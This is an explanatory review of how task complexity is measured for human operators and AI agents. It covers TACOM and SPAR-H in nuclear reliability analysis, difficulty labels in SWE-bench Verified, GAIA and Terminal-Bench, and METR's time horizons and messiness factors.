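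The evidence on workload depends heavily on one task. In *Validation of TACOM Measure*, 18 shift supervisors rated 23 emergency tasks on the NASA Task Load Index, which averages six ratings such as mental demand, effort and frustration. The researchers dropped seven tasks because the supervisors' ratings were too inconsistent, and TACOM explained 58 per cent of the variation in workload across the remaining 16. One of the dropped tasks, part of the response to a total loss of power, had the lowest complexity score of all 23 and the highest average workload. When all 23 tasks are included, the share calculated from the published figures falls to 24 per cent, and nearly all of the fall is due to that task. It was reasonable to drop the task because its ratings ranged from 36 to 83 out of 100, but doing so removed the clearest example of a structurally simple task that people found demanding.

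Park could not test TACOM against errors, because trained operators make too few of them. The closest substitute is a record of 1,095 occasions on which supervisors carried out a step of a procedure. They sometimes skipped a check they had recently made or changed the order of actions. They departed from the procedure in these ways on 3 per cent of the simplest steps, 34 per cent of those in the middle of the range and 20 per cent of the most complex. Park suggests that a shortcut saves little on simple steps, and that finding a safe one on very complex steps is too much work. These departures were often sensible, so they can't be used as a measure of error. The factory experiment scored on Wood's index is more useful as evidence that people make more mistakes as complexity rises, although it had only three tasks.

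### Complexity as one multiplier among several

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at safety-critical tasks. Completion times matter because the longer a task takes, the less time is left for other steps. If a crew must isolate a ruptured tube within 30 minutes and the work takes 20, it has 10 minutes to recognise what has happened. Field data on such emergencies are scarce, so Jung and Park's *An Analytic Method to Estimate Task Execution Time based on Task Complexity* proposes estimating completion times from a task's TACOM score.

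A widely used method called SPAR-H treats complexity as one of eight performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make failure more or less likely. The analyst starts with a basic error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem or 0.001 for carrying out an action, then multiplies it by a number for each factor. The method's 2005 manual, by David Gertman and colleagues, gives these multipliers, where 1 means normal conditions:

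| Factor | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Stress | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1, 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5, 1, 10 | 0.5, 1, 3 |
| Procedures | 0.5, 1, 5, 20, 50 | 1, 5, 20, 50 |
| Equipment and displays | 0.5, 1, 10, 50 | 0.5, 1, 10, 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 5 |

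If there is too little time to do the task, or the operator is unfit to work, the method sets the probability of failure to 1.

Suppose a crew has to diagnose a ruptured tube under high stress (2) with barely enough time (10). The error probability is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2. If the diagnosis is also highly complex (5), the product reaches 1, which would mean certain failure. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction:

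P = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

where b is the basic probability and M is the product of the multipliers. With b = 0.01 and M = 100, P is about 0.50, so high complexity has raised the estimate from 20 to 50 per cent.

In SPAR-H, an analyst decides whether a task is moderately or highly complex, so its complexity factor resembles a difficulty label more than a count like TACOM. Multiplying the factors can also count complexity twice, since a complex task takes longer and so worsens the rating for available time. Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the manual doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, combines the effects of different factors on error probability.

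### What carries over to AI agents

*Extension of TACOM to the complexity of tasks designed for abnormal situations* (Ham, Park and Jung, 2011) extended the measure from emergencies, for which it was designed, to abnormal situations. Applying it to AI agents would be a much larger step, though part of the method would transfer directly. If an agent receives a written procedure, such as a company's rules for approving refunds, an analyst can draw the graph and compute the score before any agent attempts the task. The decision levels also seem relevant, because an agent told to close a valve "if necessary" has to work out what makes it necessary, as an operator does.

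Many agents, however, receive a goal without a procedure. To score the clinic's rota, someone would first have to write out the steps, and two analysts might write them differently. Park also leaves out coordination between actions, reasoning that the procedure already orders them, but an agent working on the rota has to find a workable order itself. Park leaves out changes in the plant during a task too, assuming that some are rare and ignoring random events for simplicity, so TACOM does not account for tasks that change during the work.

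How a complexity measure should treat repeated actions depends on what limits the performer. TACOM is meant to reflect the mental effort of people, who find an action easier to repeat when they have just done it. For an agent, each repetition is another chance to fail. If an agent succeeds at each action 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete 100 repetitions without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, even though the task contains just one distinct action.

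Some SPAR-H factors have plausible counterparts for agents. Available time could become a limit on steps, and equipment could become the tools in the scaffold. Stress and fitness for duty are harder to translate. An agent's work may get worse late in a long task as its input fills with earlier results. Starting again with a shorter input could help, but a rest would not. Training is also a problem because TACOM assumes a qualified operator with basic plant knowledge. Nuclear crews train on the same procedures and must retrain regularly, but language models from different developers may differ widely in what they know about a task. Even if the same factors matter, researchers would need to estimate new weights and multipliers from agents' results. Unlike Park, they can run an agent hundreds of times from the same starting state and measure its error rate directly.

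Several recent projects combine human reliability analysis with language models to study people. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) proposes using models to generate the operator workload data that researchers lack. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) discusses using AI to update estimates of human error as conditions change, and using language models to simulate human behaviour. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao and Tong (2026) use several models together to simulate a team of operators. A simulated operator's mistake is evidence about people only if real operators make the same mistake in the same conditions.

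*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies agents' own failures, drawing on 397 records from the research literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It sorts the failures by what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of work and the ability the agent needed. The classification could help researchers choose shaping factors for agents, but it can't supply the multipliers. To estimate a multiplier, researchers need to know how often agents fail with and without the factor, and failure reports don't show how many attempts succeeded.

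## Difficulty labels in SWE-bench Verified, GAIA and Terminal-Bench

Instead of using a score such as Wood's or TACOM, benchmark authors can more simply ask someone who knows the subject to judge how hard each task is and give it a level.

### Who assigns the labels

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. In each task, the agent receives an issue, usually a user's report of a bug, and the project's code from before the fix. It must change the code so that hidden tests pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, with three checking each task. The screening removed 68 per cent of the tasks, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests might reject correct solutions.

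The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* gave them four options: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. The example for the shortest level is adding a few checks to a function, and the example for the longest is an obscure problem that takes a lot of research and changes more than 100 lines. Before answering, the developers had studied the original programmer's solution, which the agent never sees, so they could easily have underestimated how long it takes to find the bug.

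Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the time estimates rise with the size of the solution. Fixes in the three shortest levels change an average of 5, 14 and 50 lines, respectively. This is limited support for the estimates, because the developers who made them had seen the solutions and their instructions linked the longest level to the number of lines changed.

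The difficulty levels in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, depend on how many steps and tools a question requires. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions with short factual answers that an agent has to find or work out from websites, files and images. One easy question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial. In a hard one, the agent starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. It has to identify the one who looks smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space.

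GAIA's three difficulty levels are based on the steps and tools that the question writers recorded when answering their own questions. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and five steps, level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. Mialon and colleagues apply these rules loosely, so a short question that involves awkward web navigation can still be placed in level 3.

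GAIA's levels are a crude measure of component complexity, since steps correspond roughly to Wood's acts. They also avoid the circularity in Wang and colleagues' step counts, because they come from people. However, an agent may solve a question differently from the person who wrote it. For example, GPT-4 answered some questions without web access because it had memorized facts that the writers had looked up.

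Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks done by typing commands, such as training a small program to classify customer reviews. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists the authors and difficulty levels of that version's 89 tasks, of which 4 are easy, 55 medium and 30 hard. These ratings depend more on personal judgement than GAIA's counts do. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that version 3.0 starts from what a human expert would find hard. Reviewers then run agents on the task and often find that a supposedly hard task is easy, or the reverse. These trials help in choosing tasks, but a rating changed to match them would be circular.

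### Timing people on six tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked the SWE-bench Verified labels by timing skilled engineers on six of the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report that the four tasks labelled as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two labelled as one to four hours both took between two and three hours.

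METR converted each level to a single time by taking the geometric mean of its limits. This gives 3.9 minutes for the shortest level, with one minute as the lower limit, and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour level. In METR's check, the measured averages were 32.9 and 131.6 minutes. The longer tasks therefore took only four times as long as the shorter ones, compared with about 31 times as long by the label-based estimates.

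The annotators may still have been right about the engineer they had in mind, because the label assumes a few hours of preparation and METR's engineers were new to the code. Familiarity can matter a great deal. In a separate test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the success of AI agents matched what one would expect from the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. If this also holds for SWE-bench Verified, the times of engineers new to the code would predict what agents can do better than the labels do. It may not hold, because language models have probably seen the code of these popular projects during training.

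The labels were better at ranking the tasks by time. All four "short" tasks took less time than both "long" ones, which would happen by chance one time in fifteen. Brand and Denain point out that six tasks, about 1 per cent of the benchmark, are too few for strong conclusions. METR also timed nobody on tasks labelled 15 minutes to an hour, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

### How well the labels track failure

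*SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, gives success rates by difficulty level for 88 agents. Vals AI ran all the agents below with the same simple scaffold. The last column gives the AUC of the label alone, calculated for each agent from the published rates. Some entries are ranges because Vals AI rounds those rates.

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min–1 h (261) | 1–4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) | AUC of label |
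|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 0.61–0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0.50–0.52 |
| GPT 5.5 | 92% | 81% | 50% | 67% | 0.67–0.68 |
| GPT 5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% | 0.68 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% | 0.62–0.63 |

The difficulty levels are in the right order for most agents. The 77 lowest-scoring agents all did worse on the second level than on the first, and worse again on the third, but only five or six of the top eleven show the same pattern. The fourth level has just three tasks, so a single success raises an agent's score there by 33 percentage points.

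An AUC of 0.68 is only a little better than guessing, partly because the labels are coarse. A randomly chosen task that GPT 5 solved and a randomly chosen task that it failed have the same label 39 per cent of the time, in which case the label can't be used to tell them apart. More detailed measures can do better, at least on other coding tasks. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.863 on such tasks, achieved mainly by using how scattered the correct solution's edits are and how large the project is.

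GAIA's higher levels were also harder for agents, at least for older ones. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4, even with tools they had picked by hand for each question, solved no more than 30 per cent of level 1 and none of level 3. *Eliza* (2025), which introduces a framework for building agents, compares six systems, all of which score lower at each higher level. GPT-4o, for example, scores 40, 27 and 15 per cent on levels 1, 2 and 3. Agents have since improved, and the best one in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8 per cent of the 165 public questions correctly. This overall score doesn't show whether the gap between levels has narrowed.

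In Hackman's terms, GAIA's higher levels were harder for people to do but not much harder for them to succeed at. The simplest questions took them about 6 minutes and the most complex about 17, but they did well at every level and answered 92 per cent correctly overall.

The evidence for Terminal-Bench is thinner. Wizwand's *Terminal task execution on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (full)*, a page on a benchmark-results site, gives GPT-5.4 mini success rates of 75, 61.8 and 30 per cent on easy, medium and hard tasks, averaged over five attempts. Wizwand is a weaker source than the benchmark's own leaderboard, but weighting these rates by Snorkel AI's task counts does reproduce the overall score of 51.7 per cent. The rates imply an AUC of about 0.65 for the label, close to the figures for SWE-bench Verified. With an add-on called SkillsVote, the same model's success rate rose to 43.3 per cent on hard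 tasks in one configuration and fell to 65 per cent on easy ones. With only four easy tasks, that fall amounts to two fewer successes in 20 attempts.

A label also can't reflect differences between scaffolds. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), GPT 5.5 scores 76.4 per cent with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 57.3 per cent with OpenAI's Codex.

### Why labels lose information

A task's difficulty label stays the same while agents improve. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for software design, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4 per cent to 79.2 per cent by December 2025 and 97 per cent by September 2026. Vals AI's leaderboard confirms the last figure, with Claude Opus 5 at 97.00 per cent on 1 September. The 4.4 per cent figure comes from the paper that introduced the original SWE-bench, before OpenAI removed the faulty tasks. Their removal accounts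 for part of the rise, since GPT-4o's best score was 16 per cent on the original and 33.2 per cent on Verified.

A score of 97 per cent on SWE-bench Verified leaves 15 failures in 500 tasks, too few to show a reliable pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 18 tasks, all labelled as taking under an hour, and solved all 45 with longer labels. Its failures must therefore have causes other than the estimated time. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores are now too high to leave much room for improvement.

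Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the remaining failures. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks, or 25 to 50, had unclear issues or unfair tests. If that is right, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least ten faulty tasks. Lucky guesses could explain some of these passes, but a more worrying explanation is that the problems were in its training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that models do better on problems they were trained on, because they have learned details that the issue omits but the tests require. A three-hour fix is much less work for a model that has memorised the solution, so the difficulty label is a poor guide to that model's chance of failing.

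Terminal-Bench had faulty tasks too. In May 2026 its team fixed 28 of the 89, and most of the agents it compared then scored higher. Some tasks had therefore seemed difficult because of mistakes in the tests or instructions. Agents also improved quickly. When the benchmark came out, no model passed more than half of the hard tasks, but by October 2026 the best agent scored 87.64 per cent on version 2.1. If the revised tasks kept their difficulty levels, that agent must have passed at least 63 per cent of the hard tasks, even if all its failures were among them.

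The team responded by writing new tasks. Version 3.0 has 74, and the best agent in the Terminal-Bench announcement passed 34.4 per cent of them. The gap between two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, grew from 4.9 percentage points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0. With new tasks, researchers can tell agents apart again, but the meaning of "hard" also changes. The reviewer who wrote the guide thinks that many tasks that seemed reasonable for version 2.0 would now be too easy. To compare tasks from different versions, researchers need a common scale. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) builds one with item response theory.

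### The case for labels

Difficulty labels take little work to collect. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified came from one multiple-choice question and a short explanation, which were part of a review that the developers were doing anyway. By contrast, timing people on the tasks used by Kwa and colleagues took 2,529 hours of human work. Labels also require no agent runs, so a benchmark's developers can use them to balance easy and hard tasks before testing any agents.

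Labels can also reflect what annotators know about a task beyond its number of steps. For example, a five-line fix may depend on an obscure rule that takes an afternoon to find. Its step count would be low, but a developer who has read the solution can recognise the difficulty and choose a longer time estimate. GAIA's loose rules similarly let annotators raise a question's level when its few steps are unusually awkward.

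This flexibility makes it hard to tell what a label measures. A fix in SWE-bench Verified may take three hours because it needs many small edits, because the edits depend on one another, or because the bug is hard to find, and the time estimate doesn't separate these causes. GAIA counts steps but ignores dependencies between them, so looking up the populations of eight countries could get the same level as eight searches in which each needs the result of the one before.

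This evidence doesn't show how well difficulty labels perform when a task changes while the agent is working on it. GAIA's questions rely on web pages chosen for their stability and often specify a date, and SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a fixed copy of the code. For fixed tasks, a complexity measure could improve most on the middle difficulty label in SWE-bench Verified. GPT 5 solved 170 of the 261 tasks with that label and failed the other 91.

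## METR's human completion times and sixteen messiness factors

METR timed engineers on six SWE-bench Verified tasks because its evaluations depend on human completion times. It rates each task by a single number, the time a skilled person takes to complete it, and then works out how long a task each agent can handle. Times in minutes can distinguish tasks that share a label such as "15 minutes to an hour". They also put very different jobs on one scale without anyone having to decide what counts as a step.

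### From timed attempts to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single decisions that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a small program of typed commands). Another 97 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people between one minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. The other seven are machine learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each because people had eight hours to attempt them.

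The people who attempted the longer tasks worked in the same computer environment as the agents. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Of their 558 attempts, 286 succeeded. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For two successes at 30 and 120 minutes, this gives 60 minutes rather than the arithmetic mean of 75. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timings, so its researchers estimated the time.

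The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β is how sharply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The term h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The equation resembles the one from item response theory, but task difficulty comes from timing people instead of from agents' results.

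OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. If β is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the formula simplifies to P = h / (h + t). The agent's chance of success is then 39/49, or 80 per cent, on a ten-minute task and 39/519, or 8 per cent, on an eight-hour task. METR (2026) also gives a formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

h(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 and β = 1, this is 39 × 0.25, or just under ten minutes. All of these figures refer to how long people take, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

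Human time alone explains about 80 per cent of the variation in the agents' average success rates. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Models from GPT-4 onwards passed at least 97 per cent of the shortest tasks, while no model before o3 passed more than 11 per cent of the eight-hour ones. Any measure that separated very short tasks from very long ones would therefore explain much of the variation. Kwa and colleagues did not check whether difficulty labels would have done as well on the same tasks.

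### The horizons in 2026

The 2025 study found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task collection with a larger one of 228 tasks and remeasured some of the same models.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Confidence interval on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
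| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The same agent could therefore have a very different horizon on another collection of tasks. The estimated doubling time for growth since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

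The new collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. These long tasks came to matter most as agents improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

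METR revised the collection again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended and much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

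METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. However, if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because tasks look shorter when only successful attempts are counted. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the growth rate wrong too.

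METR also measured these horizons mostly on software tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth there but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### If every minute carries the same risk

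The fitted curve describes how success falls with length but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50 per cent horizon h is now a half-life. This is the same assumption as a fixed 95 per cent chance at each step, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Ord's formula and METR's give similar results near the horizon but not far beyond it. For an agent with a 39-minute horizon, they predict:

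| Human time | METR's curve with β = 1 | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 39 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 78 minutes | 33% | 25% |
| 156 minutes | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 8% | 0.02% |

Ord judged that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well and preferred constant risk because it has one adjustable number instead of two. Constant risk also predicts that the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. METR's 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR later found that its program had applied an unintended penalty when fitting the curves, and corrected this in March 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the revised figures as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Both ratios are close to Ord's prediction, but METR's curve also gives 0.36 if β is about 1.4, so the ratio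 can't show which curve is right.

The long tasks are more informative. On the seven eight-hour research problems, o1 succeeded 7 per cent of the time, whereas constant risk predicts 0.02 per cent. With only seven problems, the result may come from o1 being good at just one, but that would also be evidence against a single rate of risk for all tasks.

GPT-5's results also suggest that success depends on more than a task's length. METR runs each task about six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the time horizon METR had then measured for it, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure depended only on length, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on fewer than 7 per cent of these tasks.

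Ord anticipated this possibility, noting that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50 per cent at about 30 minutes. A single half-life of 30 minutes would predict 2.5 per cent success at 160 minutes, but this agent succeeds 25 per cent of the time, almost entirely on the safer tasks. So risk could be constant within each task even though no single constant rate fits the whole collection. Predicting failure would then require both the human time and the risk per minute, which might depend on the dependencies and changes that Wood described.

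Constant risk within a task is also doubtful, because it implies that earlier mistakes don't affect later ones. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. In the same experiments, the accuracy of Qwen3 with reasoning stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. Agents have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 agent, but 2 of 32 by o1.

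People succeed at long tasks more often than they would if their risk of failure were constant over time. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours. Ord puts the constant-risk prediction for 12 hours at about 6 per cent, but it should be 0.4 per cent, because 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours. The gap is therefore even larger than Ord thought. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine strong and weak contractors, which would have the same effect as combining safe and risky tasks.

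### Does difficulty rise evenly with time?

METR's curve assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same amount of difficulty for agents. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked this by estimating difficulty from the agents' results and only then comparing it with human time. They used a version of item response theory with an extra parameter:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how well the task separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty has an 88 per cent chance of success if a is 2, but only 62 per cent if a is 0.5.

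On METR's 170 tasks, difficulty, b, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the fitted line accounted for 81 per cent of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take people about eleven and a half hours. BRIDGE uses this line to estimate human times for benchmarks that lack them, such as MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. It also estimates that the length of the longest tasks agents can complete doubles about every six months.

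This supports using human time to measure how difficult tasks are for agents. The evidence is less independent of METR's work than Liu and colleagues suggest, because the line that converts difficulty into hours is fitted to METR's tasks and timings. BRIDGE also can't predict whether agents will fail a new task, because it needs their results on that task to estimate its difficulty, b.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found an important exception to the straight-line relationship. They fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human completion time, though it was close to linear elsewhere. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. In BRIDGE, the increases from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to five hours each add about 2.8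 units of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found the first increase much easier for agents.

The human times may partly explain this. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So a 15-minute task might involve little more real work than a 5-minute one. Whatever the cause, human time poorly predicts which short tasks an agent will fail.

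### What messiness adds

Models that differ in overall ability still tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models' results, so something besides length must make certain tasks hard for many of them. METR's researchers suspected that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. They listed sixteen features that might make a task messy. Two contractors and a researcher then marked each feature as present or absent in every task of a minute or longer. A task's messiness score is the number of features present.

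The list doesn't come from Wood's model. Matching the sixteen factors to it gives this result:

| Closest part of Wood's model | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Dynamic complexity | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing; an opponent exploits weak play |
| Coordinative complexity | The work needs real-time coordination; the agent can't easily tell which effects its own actions caused |
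| Component complexity | The agent must seek out information; it has no ready way to check its answer |
| None | The task comes from real life; it uses up a limited resource; the agent can't easily start again; an irreversible mistake is likely; the scoring is not fully automatic; the result must meet unstated requirements; the scoring rules are unclear; the agent must modify itself; it must improve itself; the situation is novel |

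Some of these matches are loose. Causes are unclear when, for example, an agent tries to speed up a computer system that also slows down at random, because the agent can't tell whether its last change did any harm. Wood's formulas would count a dependency in this system the same way whether it was obvious or hidden. An opponent belongs under dynamic complexity only if its responses change what the agent has to do.

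The ten factors with no match mostly concern the consequences of mistakes and the standard for success. Wood's index would give deleting a file the same score whether or not a backup existed. Unclear scoring is closer to Campbell's conflict between desired outcomes, since the agent may have to trade one goal against another without knowing how much each counts. The factor for irreversible mistakes depends on human skill as well as the task. It applies if a performer at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have more than a 20 per cent chance of making such a mistake in the first half of the work.

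Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. Messiness explained 25 per cent of the variation that length had left unexplained (R² = 0.251). The clinic's real rota would get five points: it comes from real life, colleagues fall ill during the work, the work requires coordinating with them, a person has to judge the result, and nobody has written down the standard of fairness. The benchmark version might get none of these. If the estimate held for rotas, an agent would succeed about 40 percentage points less often on the real one.

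Kwa and colleagues warn that this estimate may be too high because they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. The method could also make it too low, because messy tasks tend to be long and the analysis first attributes to length everything that length can predict, including some of the effect of messiness. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so these data don't show whether success keeps falling at the same rate on tasks that messy.

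The result is also weak evidence about dynamic or coordinative complexity. Most of METR's environments changed only when the agent acted, and no task involved working with another autonomous agent. Few tasks can have earned points for those factors, so most of the 8-point effect probably comes from the others. Kwa and colleagues report an effect only for the total score, in which a changing environment counts as much as a real-life source. Separate results for the sixteen factors would be more useful, though with so few tasks they would be very uncertain.

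In these data, agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as quickly. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. However, none of these tasks was as messy as the research paper, and METR's later tests suggest that some kinds of judgement are lagging. In the November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks have unclear standards for success, one of the factors that Wood's model leaves out.

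### Whose time?

Wang and colleagues rejected human time as a measure because it mixes the demands of a task with the abilities of whoever is timed. METR's test on issues from its own software shows how large this problem can be, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Both groups attempted four of the issues, which METR also gave to o1. Maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant they could accept the change despite small flaws.

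| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 0.875 |
| A second small fix | 5 min | 69 min | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 |

With a horizon of 39 minutes and β = 1, the maintainers' times predict an average success rate of 83 per cent for o1, and the contractors' times predict 31 per cent. The actual average score of 0.43 was closer to the contractors' prediction. The contractors were also quicker on the two issues that o1 handled well than on the two it failed. The evidence is weak, because this ordering would occur by chance one time in six and the contractors' own solutions to the latter two issues were imperfect, but it suggests that an agent new to a project resembles a newcomer more than an expert.

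The resemblance is limited, because contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while agents could handle the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents never succeeded in about 30 attempts.

Wang and colleagues are therefore right that human time is not a pure measure of task complexity. This matters less for prediction than they suggest, as long as the same kind of person is timed on every task. METR roughly does this by using skilled professionals who are new to the work. Comparing times from different groups causes problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. At 80 per cent success, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and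 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. But if the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff take, familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would still leave a substantial gap of roughly 2 to 8 times.

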